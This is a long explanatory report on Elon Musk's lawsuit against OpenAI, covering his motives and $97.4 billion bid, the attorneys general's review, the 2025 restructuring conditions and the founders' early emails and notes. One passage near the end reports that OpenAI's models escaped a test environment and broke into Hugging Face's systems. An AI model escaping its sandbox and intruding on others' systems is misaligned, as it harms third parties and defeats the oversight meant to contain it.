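As the trial opened in April 2026, OpenAI published a web page that attributes Musk's lawsuits to "jealousy, regret for walking away from OpenAI" and a wish to derail a competitor. OpenAI kept that wording when it updated the page after the verdict.

The dates give the accusation some support. Musk incorporated xAI on 9 March 2023 without announcing it. On 22 March he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI says it was the only company with a system at that level at the time. A few weeks later Musk's lawyer demanded confidential OpenAI documents, citing his status as a former donor and director, and did not mention xAI. Musk announced xAI in July, and it later joined his federal lawsuit as a plaintiff.

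xAI also sued OpenAI separately, for stealing trade secrets. A federal judge, Rita Lin, dismissed that case on 15 June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

Any account of Musk's motive is still an inference. Many researchers with no stake in xAI signed the same letter, and Musk had complained about OpenAI's secrecy and its ties to Microsoft in 2020, before he had a competing company.

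In an April filing, OpenAI (2026) said Musk had told the court in January 2026 that he wanted a single remedy, a payment of more than $100 billion from OpenAI's nonprofit to himself. That request is hard to reconcile with his claim that others had looted the charity. OpenAI accused him of dropping the request on the eve of the trial to "recast his public narrative".

Musk answered by promising the judge that he would "not seek an award for himself, xAI, or any fund that he controls", according to MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026). He also dropped his fraud claims before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, 2026). The promise did not address competition. Musk still wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and restore OpenAI as a full nonprofit, which would probably have helped xAI whoever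 received the money.

Musk could still be right about the charity even if his motive is selfish. A selfish motive is a reason to check his claims carefully, and OpenAI's claims need the same care because it also gains if the public distrusts a competitor.

### The $97.4 billion offer

On 10 February 2025, Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board an offer of $97.375 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The buyers were xAI and a group of investors that included Baron Capital and Valor Management, some of them with large stakes in Musk's other companies. The lawyer told the press the buyers would match or exceed any higher bid. Musk said it was time for OpenAI to return to being the "open-source, safety-focused force for good it once was", according to The Verge's *OpenAI countersues Elon Musk*.

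The offer came six days after the judge heard Musk's request for an emergency order to stop the restructuring. She refused it in March. OpenAI was planning to have the nonprofit exchange its interest in the capped-profit company for shares in the new one, which might require someone to put a price on that interest. A public bid of $97.4 billion would make a lower price hard to defend.

Altman turned the offer down on X the same day, offering to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion instead. He then said in a television interview that Musk had probably lived his whole life "from a position of insecurity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says Elon Musk is not a happy person*). The board commissioned legal and financial analyses before unanimously refusing the offer on 14 February. Its chair, Bret Taylor, said that OpenAI was "not for sale". By then Musk had said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI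 gave up its for-profit plans, according to Law360.

On 9 April 2025 OpenAI countersued Musk and xAI for unfair competition under California law and for interference with its relationships with investors, employees and customers. It called the offer a sham, and pointed out that the letter contained no evidence of financing and that none of the investors had examined the business. One of them, Ron Baron, said on television that he had committed $5 million, about 0.005% of the price, and suggested that the aim was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. OpenAI traced the figure of 97.4 to a joke about 974 Praf, a character in a science fiction series by Iain Banks.

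This evidence raises real doubt about the offer without proving it was fake. Buyers often send a letter of intent before they inspect a company's accounts or complete financing. Baron's remark is more damaging, but he was a very small backer who admitted he had not followed the matter closely.

According to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*, Musk asked the court to dismiss the counterclaim, arguing that OpenAI was attacking protected speech, including his warnings to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Gonzalez Rogers refused on 12 August 2025, BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported. Her refusal meant that OpenAI's allegations could support a legal claim if true, but it did not decide whether they were true.

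OpenAI wanted the court to hear the counterclaim at the main trial instead of putting it on hold, according to Reuters. But the questions put to the jury in May 2026 all concerned Musk's claims, according to the Bay Area news site Local News Matters (2026). The jury therefore did not decide whether the offer was a sham, and no later ruling on this seems to be public.

The offer did come up at the trial. On 30 April, Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document during his cross-examination, which opened the way to potentially damaging evidence about the bid. The judge paused the trial to question the lawyers, according to Atkins (2026), *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*.

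Both sides can use the offer. It helps Musk because it put a high market price on what the nonprofit stood to give up, and because his promise to withdraw it suggests that he cared more about stopping the restructuring than about owning OpenAI. OpenAI told the judge that the offer exposed his lawsuit as "an improper bid to undermine a competitor". The defendants also argued at trial that Musk had done what he accused them of, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The offer fits that argument, since Musk proposed to move a charity's assets to his own company and a group of private investors.

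OpenAI cannot easily make full use of both its charge that Musk's $97.4 billion offer was hypocritical and its counterclaim that the offer was a sham. If the offer was a sham, Musk never meant to take the assets, and it shows hostility more than hypocrisy. If he was serious, the charge of hypocrisy is strong but the counterclaim is weak. Musk has a similar difficulty, because the investors would presumably have wanted a return, and he did not explain how an open-source charity would provide one.

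OpenAI's complaint that Musk had artificially raised "the floor for the nonprofit's valuation" also helps him. Although a false price can mislead investors and disrupt a restructuring, a higher valuation would normally benefit a charity that is exchanging its assets for shares, and the nonprofit was one of the parties making the complaint.

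## Critics who say the public, not Musk, was wronged

Many critics of OpenAI, including former employees, AI researchers, charities and labour groups, agree with Musk that its nonprofit gave up too much. But they argue that the nonprofit held its assets for the public, so the public was the victim, not Musk. Most of them took their complaint to state officials instead of a court. Few of them call it theft, though the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz used the language of theft in October 2025. The others usually write of an abandoned mission or a broken legal duty.

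### Who may enforce a charity's purpose

If the directors of an ordinary company misuse its property, the shareholders can sue. A charity has no shareholders, and the people it exists to help, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity, are often too numerous or too scattered to act for themselves. American law therefore normally leaves such lawsuits to the state attorney general, the state's chief lawyer. This also protects charities, because directors could hardly run one if any member of the public could sue them over any decision.

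Two states have this power over OpenAI. It is incorporated in Delaware, where Attorney General Kathy Jennings legally represents a charity's beneficiaries, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California Attorney General Rob Bonta supervises charities that do business or hold assets in his state, even if they incorporated elsewhere. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI is based on a state law that gives him "primary responsibility" for this supervision.

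Other people can sue only in limited circumstances. California law gives that right to a charity's own members, directors and officers, and OpenAI's lawyers argued at the trial that Musk was no longer any of these, according to NTD's *Jury Rules Against Elon Musk in His Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. A private person can also ask the attorney general for permission to sue on the state's behalf, as a "relator". A donor may have a claim if he attached binding conditions to his gift, but otherwise he has no more say over the money than anyone else. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without "a binding legal contract" cannot stop a nonprofit from becoming a for-profit.

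Musk tried to sue both as a donor and on California's behalf. He and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, applied to be relators, private parties who sue for the state, but California turned them down on 14 April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). The state did not see how his action served the public interest, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). Caitlin Noble, a senior lawyer in Attorney General Bonta's office, also wrote that a relator normally has no personal stake, whereas Musk apparently "seeks the charitable assets for his own use", in a letter quoted in MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025). Musk and his investors had offered to buy those assets two months before the refusal.

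Musk asked the state to reconsider. MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025) reports that Noble replied in June, "as a courtesy", that the law did not provide for reconsideration.

Noble's letter is the clearest official statement that Musk was the wrong person to bring the complaint. Her office was already investigating OpenAI's plans, and she was not deciding whether his complaint was right.

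Musk's claim as a donor got further. In March 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers called it a "toss-up" whether his gifts had created a charitable trust, since no contract or gift agreement set out any conditions. But Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025) reported that she agreed with him that using "the public's money" to turn a nonprofit into a for-profit causes "significant and irreparable harm". Joe Grundfest, an emeritus professor at Stanford Law School, took the ruling to mean that she saw potential merit in the claim but needed more evidence, according to Local News Matters. In January 2026 she let the claim go to trial. So even in Musk's own lawsuit, the harm the judge described was to the public, and he could raise it only by trying to show that his donations came with conditions.

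### What the critics asked for

The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen cited Musk's claims about OpenAI's growing secrecy in a letter urging Bonta to investigate, but it did not ask a court to rule for Musk. The group announced the letter in *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*.

Some of those who lobbied Bonta had interests of their own. Meta, for example, competes with OpenAI in developing AI models, as Musk does. In December 2024 it asked Bonta to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit. Like Musk's lawyers, Meta warned that other start-ups could exploit the tax status of nonprofits, with "seismic implications for Silicon Valley", according to The Markup (2025).

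The critics who had no competing business made their main statements in April 2025, when OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta over the plan. The next month, OpenAI (2025) replied to him that many of the petition's legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts", and pointed out that Musk was already making some of them in court.

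Twelve former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Musk's federal lawsuit, in a request filed by Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig (Goldman, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, 2025). They wrote that taking away the nonprofit's controlling role "would fundamentally violate its mission" (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight*, 2025). They also said it would betray the employees and donors who had relied on OpenAI's commitments (MLex, *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit*, 2025).

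The former employees opposed OpenAI's attempt to have the suit dismissed, so they at least wanted Musk's case to continue. Gonzalez Rogers declined to accept their brief because it made factual claims and did not help her with the legal questions. Her refusal was therefore not a judgment on whether those claims were true.

Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), addressed to Bonta and Jennings, made the fullest argument. More than 30 people signed it, including nine former OpenAI employees and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, Fortune reported. OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the signers argued that building AGI is only one way to pursue it. OpenAI's charter even commits it to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious developer that comes close to AGI first.

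The signers said that under the capped-profit structure of 2019, the nonprofit was to govern any AGI, and an attorney general could enforce its directors' duty to the public. Under the December 2024 plan, they said, only shareholders could sue the new company's directors for neglecting the public benefit, and shareholders would mostly want larger returns.

On this view, the plan would have taken something from the public even if the nonprofit had received a fair price. The signers wrote that "no amount of money" would serve the nonprofit's purpose better than control over a leading AI company. That directly answers OpenAI's claim that its nonprofit is now richer than donations could have made it. Unlike a charity for curing a disease, which can sell a business and spend the money on research, a charity that exists to steer AGI cannot easily buy back its influence over the company that builds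 it.

The argument assumes that the nonprofit could use its control over the business. Altman's quick return after the board dismissed him in 2023 suggests that this control was already weaker in practice than on paper, but that could equally be a reason to strengthen the board.

The signers asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI explain how the restructuring would serve its purpose, and to stop any version that ended the nonprofit's control. They did not ask for money or for the removal of Altman and Brockman.

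### How the attorneys general changed the plan

Jennings had opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news of OpenAI's plans. She hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, to examine the deal. California started earlier. Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (October 2025) that his office had been investigating for a year and a half.

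The Delaware Department of Justice attributed OpenAI's May 2025 decision to keep the nonprofit in control to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, also acknowledged that the company had changed its plan in discussion with the two states, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Musk's lawsuit may have added pressure.

The open letter's organisers, who continued to publish as Not For Private Gain (2025), told the attorneys general that the new plan "might be a step in the right direction", but that OpenAI had given too few details to tell. Control can mean anything from running a business to choosing some of its directors.

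In September 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware warned OpenAI's board about safety after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT. They wrote that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that they would enforce it, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). They were applying charity law to the safety of a commercial product, which they could do only while a charity controlled the business.

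### The conditions of October 2025

California signed its agreement with OpenAI on 27 October 2025. The next day Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection" with largely the same conditions, and OpenAI completed the recapitalisation.

The nonprofit keeps control through special Class N shares. As long as it holds them, its board alone appoints the directors of the new public benefit corporation, and can remove them. The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or create other shares that carry a vote on directors.

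On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, which is the same as the nonprofit's, and not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area and can halt a model's release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors. Within a year, at least one more director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board.

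The nonprofit must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or a loss of its right to appoint directors. During that time Attorney General Bonta can hire experts to study the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. The notice requirement doesn't let him block a change, so he would probably have to go to court to stop one. The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

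The agreement does not stop the nonprofit's board from giving up the Class N shares, and most of the promised control with them. Doing so would presumably count as a change of control and require notice, but nearly all the people making that decision would also be directors of the company.

### Whether the agreements settled the matter

OpenAI's defenders say the attorneys general's review answers the charge that the charity was stolen. Jennings and Bonta represent the public, and they examined the deal for more than a year and obtained changes before letting it proceed. Jennings said the commitments would let OpenAI remain "one of the world's largest nonprofits" while strengthening the safeguards on its technology. If the public is the injured party, its legal representatives' consent is the closest thing to the owner's permission, and people do not usually call a transfer theft when the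 owner's representative has agreed to it.

In the agreement with California, Bonta promised not to object to one transaction, the 2025 recapitalisation. He did not find that OpenAI had treated the nonprofit fairly since 2019, and both sides kept their rights over any other transaction or lawsuit. His promise also depended on OpenAI having given him complete and accurate information, including its assurance that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. The defence is therefore strong for the 2025 deal but does little to answer complaints about the earlier transfer of staff and technology.

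Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). The first half of his remark fits the text of the California agreement. "Hastily" is less fair, because the states had spent months negotiating the deal, although California signed it only about two weeks after OpenAI's formal notice.

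The open letter's organisers reached a mixed verdict. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), they called the result a "substantial improvement" on the 2024 plan but still contrary to OpenAI's mission. One of them, the former OpenAI employee Page Hedley, described the new safety rules as "silver linings" in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. Their comparison of the three structures explains why both judgements can be true:

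| | Structure of 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole business | None | Appoints directors, can remove them, and must approve safety decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Through the nonprofit's control of the business | None | Through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the states' conditions |

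Not For Private Gain also gave two reasons to doubt that the power to appoint directors amounts to control. When the deal closed, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter was also a director of the company, so the nonprofit's directors would mostly be supervising themselves. Shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and investors could use that power against directors who seemed too devoted to the mission. The nonprofit's large shareholding makes this difficult, so the overlapping boards are the more serious problem.

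### The critics during and after the trial

On 6 May 2026, before the verdict in Musk's trial, a coalition of California labour, philanthropic and civic groups called EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to revisit his agreement. Its members said the trial had revealed that OpenAI's leaders judged its structure by what they personally stood to gain, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether its board could protect them.

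Orson Aguilar, who leads one of the member groups, said there was growing evidence that OpenAI had "withheld important facts" from Bonta. This may be the coalition's most important claim, because Bonta's promise not to object depended on full disclosure. Proof that OpenAI had hidden something material could give him grounds to reopen the deal. In its announcement, the coalition said the evidence suggested that OpenAI had withheld facts, but did not show that it had.

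Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the coalition also asked Bonta to investigate a contract between OpenAI and the chip company Cerebras. Altman and Brockman both own shares in Cerebras.

The jury's finding that Musk had sued too late applied only to his claims, not to these critics' argument that the public was wronged. The University of Western Australia's commentary *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* described the verdict as "a statement about timing, not purpose" and called OpenAI "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder". Legal observers told the Daily Journal that the case still raised major questions about founders' promises and corporate accountability (*OpenAI verdict leaves bigger AI questions unresolved*, 2026).

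By September the open letter's organisers had reviewed whether OpenAI was keeping 20 of its commitments to the states (Not For Private Gain, 2026). They called the restructuring "a major loss for the public". They rated thirteen commitments as kept or presumably kept, three as possibly broken, and the rest as partly kept or still uncertain. They found none that OpenAI had clearly broken. The three possibly broken commitments concerned putting safety ahead of profit, giving the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and having a majority of independent directors on the company's board.

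Kolter gave the best evidence for the new structure. He testified at the trial that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that its requests for information had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted. The committee therefore has some real power, although he did not say which models it delayed or why.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test in late June but advised that there was no need to stop it. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told Kolter's committee, and found no public sign that the committee had its own staff. Taylor had testified in May that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization".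 The nonprofit's committee can block a release, so this description is odd, and it gives some support to the critics' fear that OpenAI regards the nonprofit mainly as a source of grants.

On 9 September OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, only to the nonprofit's board, which met the states' deadline for a second director who did not serve on both boards. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published on the agreement's first anniversary, apparently by EyesOnOpenAI, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still served on both boards.

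The review also accused OpenAI of removing safety from its mission, whereas Not For Private Gain had found the mission unchanged. The two may refer to different texts, since an organisation can reword its public description of its mission without amending the legal charter that the states' conditions protect.

Bonta's office has since announced an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. Unlike Musk, Bonta does not need to show that he gave OpenAI money or attached conditions to it. If he believes OpenAI has broken its agreement with California, he can take the dispute to a state court in San Francisco.

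## What the founders agreed about profit and open source

Musk, unlike Bonta, had to show that his donations came with conditions. He named two conditions, that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that its technology would be open source. The founders wrote a good deal about both, but their statements differ in how binding they are. An organisation may revise an aim as circumstances change. A promise to a donor binds the organisation morally and sometimes legally. A restriction on a gift limits what the organisation may do with the money, and a court can enforce it. Musk's lawyers treated OpenAI's early statements as promises and restrictions, while OpenAI's lawyers treated nearly all of them as aims.

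### The founding documents

Before OpenAI existed, Musk doubted that it should be only a nonprofit. On 20 November 2015 Altman sent him a plan for one, and Musk replied that "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better (a C corp is an ordinary company with shareholders). OpenAI published the exchange in December 2024. Altman also told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. The bylaws of January 2016 contain no such clause, but Altman's statement shows that both men knew before the launch that OpenAI might keep some of its work to itself.

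The founders chose a nonprofit anyway. Its certificate of incorporation, which created it under Delaware law on 8 December 2015, states that OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's registry of charities, includes the certificate's full text.

In that sentence, "seek to" requires effort but not a result, and "when applicable" leaves somebody, presumably the board, to decide which technology should be open. The certificate gives no test for deciding. An organisation could publish some models, withhold others and still claim to be seeking to open its technology, though it could hardly claim that if it published nothing for years.

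The wording about profit is much firmer. OpenAI "is not organized for the private gain of any person", its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes, and no director, officer or other private person may ever benefit from its assets or income. If OpenAI closes, whatever is left after its debts must go to another charity or to a government. American charities normally adopt clauses like these to qualify for tax exemption, so OpenAI's were not a concession to Musk. The clauses also do not forbid a charity from owning a company.

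OpenAI announced its launch three days later. The announcement said that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", as papers, blog posts or code, and that OpenAI would share any patents with the world (OpenAI, 2015). It did not use the words "open source". Some readers took the announcement as a guarantee. *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (Higginbotham, 2015) reported that any advances would be publicly available.

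The announcement originally had a safety qualifier too. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the text on the day of the launch, including OpenAI's hope that AI will be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". OpenAI's website now has only "as possible". The change is odd because "safely" supports OpenAI's side of the argument.

OpenAI made its plainest commitment to openness in 2016, when it applied for tax exemption. It told the tax authorities that sharing research with the public was "central to the mission" and that it would release its software under open-source licences, according to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It also said it intended to keep ownership of its intellectual property. It could do both, because developers of open-source software normally keep the copyright and license everyone else to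 use it. This time OpenAI did not add "when applicable", but the application described its plans to a government agency and was not an agreement with a donor.

In April 2020 OpenAI amended its certificate to remove the reference to open source. It would now "seek to distribute" its technology for the public benefit when applicable, as OpenAI (2025) noted in its motion to end Musk's case. "Distribute" can include selling access to a model while keeping the model secret. Under the 2016 bylaws only the directors voted on such amendments, so the board could change the aim without asking any donor. The amendment suggests that somebody at OpenAI thought the old wording might cause trouble, even with its qualifiers.

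### The email about not sharing the science

On 2 January 2016, less than a month after OpenAI's launch, Ilya Sutskever, then its research director, emailed Musk that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, a few days after Musk first sued, to argue that Musk had never understood the mission to require publishing AGI.

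The date makes the email more damaging to Musk. OpenAI's California registration lists 7 January 2016 as the date it first received assets, five days after he replied. If he believed permanent openness was a condition of his gifts, he had agreed to an exception before the money began to arrive.

Still, the full email helps OpenAI less than OpenAI's excerpt, which breaks off with an ellipsis. Sutskever went on to say that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, and perhaps the medium term, because it helped with recruitment. This suggests that openness was partly a way to attract people who believed in it.

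Sutskever was also discussing a particular danger raised in an article, which argued that publishing everything would make it easier for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI. Musk agreed that OpenAI could keep secrets for that reason, but nobody asked him in January 2016 whether it could also keep them to protect a commercial product.

### The 2017 talks

By the summer of 2017, Musk was as ready as his co-founders to give up the purely nonprofit structure. On 13 July, Brockman told Shivon Zilis, then Musk's liaison with OpenAI, that Musk had called the nonprofit right for the early days but thought it "may not be the right one now". A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's AI ambitions, calling it "another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a timetable: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit doing research and hardware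 from 2018, and at some point a government project.

On 11 August 2017 OpenAI's software beat one of the best human players at Dota 2. Musk wrote to his co-founders that night to ask for a meeting or call the next afternoon. He said it was "time to make the next step for OpenAI" and called the victory "the triggering event". The founders spent the next six weeks negotiating the terms of a for-profit company.

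OpenAI registered with California as a charity during these talks. The state received the form, which lists Musk as a director, on 28 August. In it, OpenAI described its research as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and said it wanted to share its plans openly. A week later, Zilis told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50% and 60% of the new company. The form was accurate about the nonprofit at the time, but all four founders were discussing a different future for OpenAI. That is a good reason not to treat its public statements of its aims as settled intentions.

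Musk described the control he wanted in a mid-September email. He would have the right to appoint four directors, and Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would hold three seats, so Musk's appointees would be a majority of the first seven. He expected the board to grow to twelve or sixteen as new investors and independent directors joined. With sixteen directors, his four would have a quarter of the votes, which he called his "min comfort level".

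Musk said his initial control would soon end, but the rules he proposed made that uncertain. A new director would have needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors. Once Musk had filled his four seats, any two of his appointees could have blocked the new directors who were supposed to dilute his power. His co-founders' worry about control was therefore reasonable, whatever he intended.

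OpenAI says the co-founders came close to accepting. On 15 September Musk's wealth manager registered the company as Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies. Five days later Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, with the subject "Honest Thoughts". He wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that OpenAI existed to avoid an AGI dictatorship. He also told Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. He admitted that he and Brockman had let the prospect of a financial return within two or three years influence their decisions.

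Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He told his co-founders they could either do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding them until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman told Zilis that he would also like to continue with that structure.

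Musk's email comes closer than anything else in the published correspondence to setting an explicit condition on a donation. The timing is awkward for him, because only days earlier he had been negotiating for a majority of a for-profit company. But a donor may change his mind, and the condition still counts even if he set it in anger. The larger difficulty is whether anybody accepted it. Altman expressed enthusiasm and Brockman a wish, but neither wrote that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit.

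The commitment Musk wanted is also unclear. OpenAI says Zilis explained in early October that Brockman and Sutskever should give Musk two more board seats, agree not to quit for some time, and sign an agreement not to recruit OpenAI's staff. OpenAI says they considered these terms but never accepted them. If that is right, Musk knew he had not received the firm commitment he had asked for.

He kept paying the rent, however. He testified before the trial that he agreed to continue funding OpenAI once he understood that its mission as "a nonprofit open-source company" would continue. Judge Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* recounts that he also testified that in 2017 he had begun to suspect his co-founders of wanting a closed, profit-maximising company. OpenAI argued that Musk could not have relied on anyone's reassurances if he had those suspicions.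 The judge thought a jury could find that the reassurances had convinced him. Either way, Altman and Brockman reassured him in September, after he had given most of his money. His $5 million quarterly gifts had stopped in August, so only the later rent, roughly $10 million, could have depended on what they told him.

### Brockman's private notes

Brockman kept notes of meetings and of his own thoughts, which Musk's lawyers obtained for the lawsuit and call a diary. The most disputed are from 6 November 2017, when he, Altman and Sutskever were deciding how to proceed with Musk. The sentences that Musk's lawyers quoted compare as follows with what OpenAI added in its January 2026 post:

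| Subject | What Musk's lawyers quoted | What OpenAI added |
|---|---|---|
| What the co-founders wanted | "we truly want the b-corp" | They preferred the nonprofit to joining Tesla, and listed a well-funded nonprofit as their second choice |
| Telling Musk they were committed to the nonprofit | If they became a B-corp three months later, "then it was a lie" | They should instead tell him they had concerns and wanted to see how much money they could raise |
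| Musk's likely complaint | It would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him" | Brockman was imagining "a very nasty fight" if they turned OpenAI into a for-profit without Musk |
| Converting OpenAI without Musk | It would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" | Sutskever felt they should try to make the nonprofit work and persuade Musk to stay |

"B-corp" here means a public benefit corporation. Musk's lawyers read the notes as a confession that his co-founders had assured him of their commitment to the nonprofit while planning to abandon it. The September assurances came about six weeks before these notes, so for that reading to be right, Brockman or Altman must have either already preferred a for-profit in September or repeated the assurances later, when they no longer meant them.

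They had certainly preferred a for-profit earlier in September, since they were negotiating for one. Altman may have been sincere when he then wrote that he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit, because the only for-profit proposal had just collapsed. By 6 November he was telling Brockman and Sutskever "let's figure out the b-corp" if they would not be happy in the nonprofit.

OpenAI reads the notes as Brockman trying not to lie. It says "committed" refers to the package of terms that Zilis had passed on, and that Brockman decided against accepting it because he might not be able to keep his word. The passage fits this reading in one respect. Right after writing that a commitment would be a lie, Brockman drafted a more cautious statement, and his notes of what they told Musk are close to that draft. They said they wanted to get more results in the nonprofit and raise money there. They then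 tried to raise money.

But OpenAI's account also depends on Musk having known what his co-founders wanted. It says their preference for a B-corp "was not a secret" and that they shared it with him and his staff. If so, it is hard to see why Brockman thought Musk could correctly accuse them of not having been honest about "still wanting to do the for profit". The extra context does not make that sentence less damaging. The most likely explanation is that Brockman told Musk something true about the next few months but did not mention what he hoped would follow, which was not candid but falls short of a false promise.

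OpenAI's January post also left out some entries that the judge quoted. In September Brockman had asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In a note headed "our plan", a few days after the 6 November meeting, he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that they had been thinking of switching to a for-profit. These entries show that money was among his motives, but not what he told Musk.

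In the line about stealing, Brockman was describing a conversion against Musk's wishes while Musk was still involved. Musk's lawyers have to show that the for-profit arm of 2019 was that same conversion, only delayed. OpenAI has to show that Musk's departure in between changed the situation, which depends on how he left.

### Musk's departure and the 2019 company

In January 2018 the founders considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a public sale of newly created digital currency. OpenAI says that the plan involved a for-profit subsidiary and that Musk supported the plan in mid-January. The email OpenAI published contains only his rejection on 31 January, when he wrote that the sale would result in "a massive loss of credibility" for OpenAI.

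Brockman answered the same day with a long plan for expanding OpenAI. He called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool" and wrote that to keep it, they must try their best "to remain a non-profit". Musk's side cites this as another assurance. But Brockman also reported that potential backers were much keener to invest than to donate, and that Altman was working on a new "fundraising structure". An attentive reader would have understood that these backers would want something in return.

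Musk preferred a different solution, and in early February he forwarded a suggestion that OpenAI should "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", calling it "exactly right". The phrase apparently means that Tesla's profits would pay for OpenAI's research. OpenAI describes the proposal as a merger with a starting budget of $1 billion. Either way, a charity meant to serve humanity would have depended on a company answerable to its shareholders. Gonzalez Rogers recorded that Musk insisted during the discussions on a "philanthropic endeavor", but nothing published explains how he would have protected that inside Tesla.

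His co-founders refused, and Musk left the board on 20 or 21 February but agreed to keep donating and advising. According to OpenAI, he told staff at a farewell meeting that they should pursue their own path to raising billions of dollars a year. If he said this, he can hardly have expected them to rely on donations alone, which he had already found inadequate. But it would not show that he agreed to any particular way of sharing the profits.

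When Altman told Microsoft about a possible commercial venture in March 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an internal email whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott had no part in the founders' talks, so his email cannot establish that they made a promise, but it does show how an informed outsider understood OpenAI's public statements.

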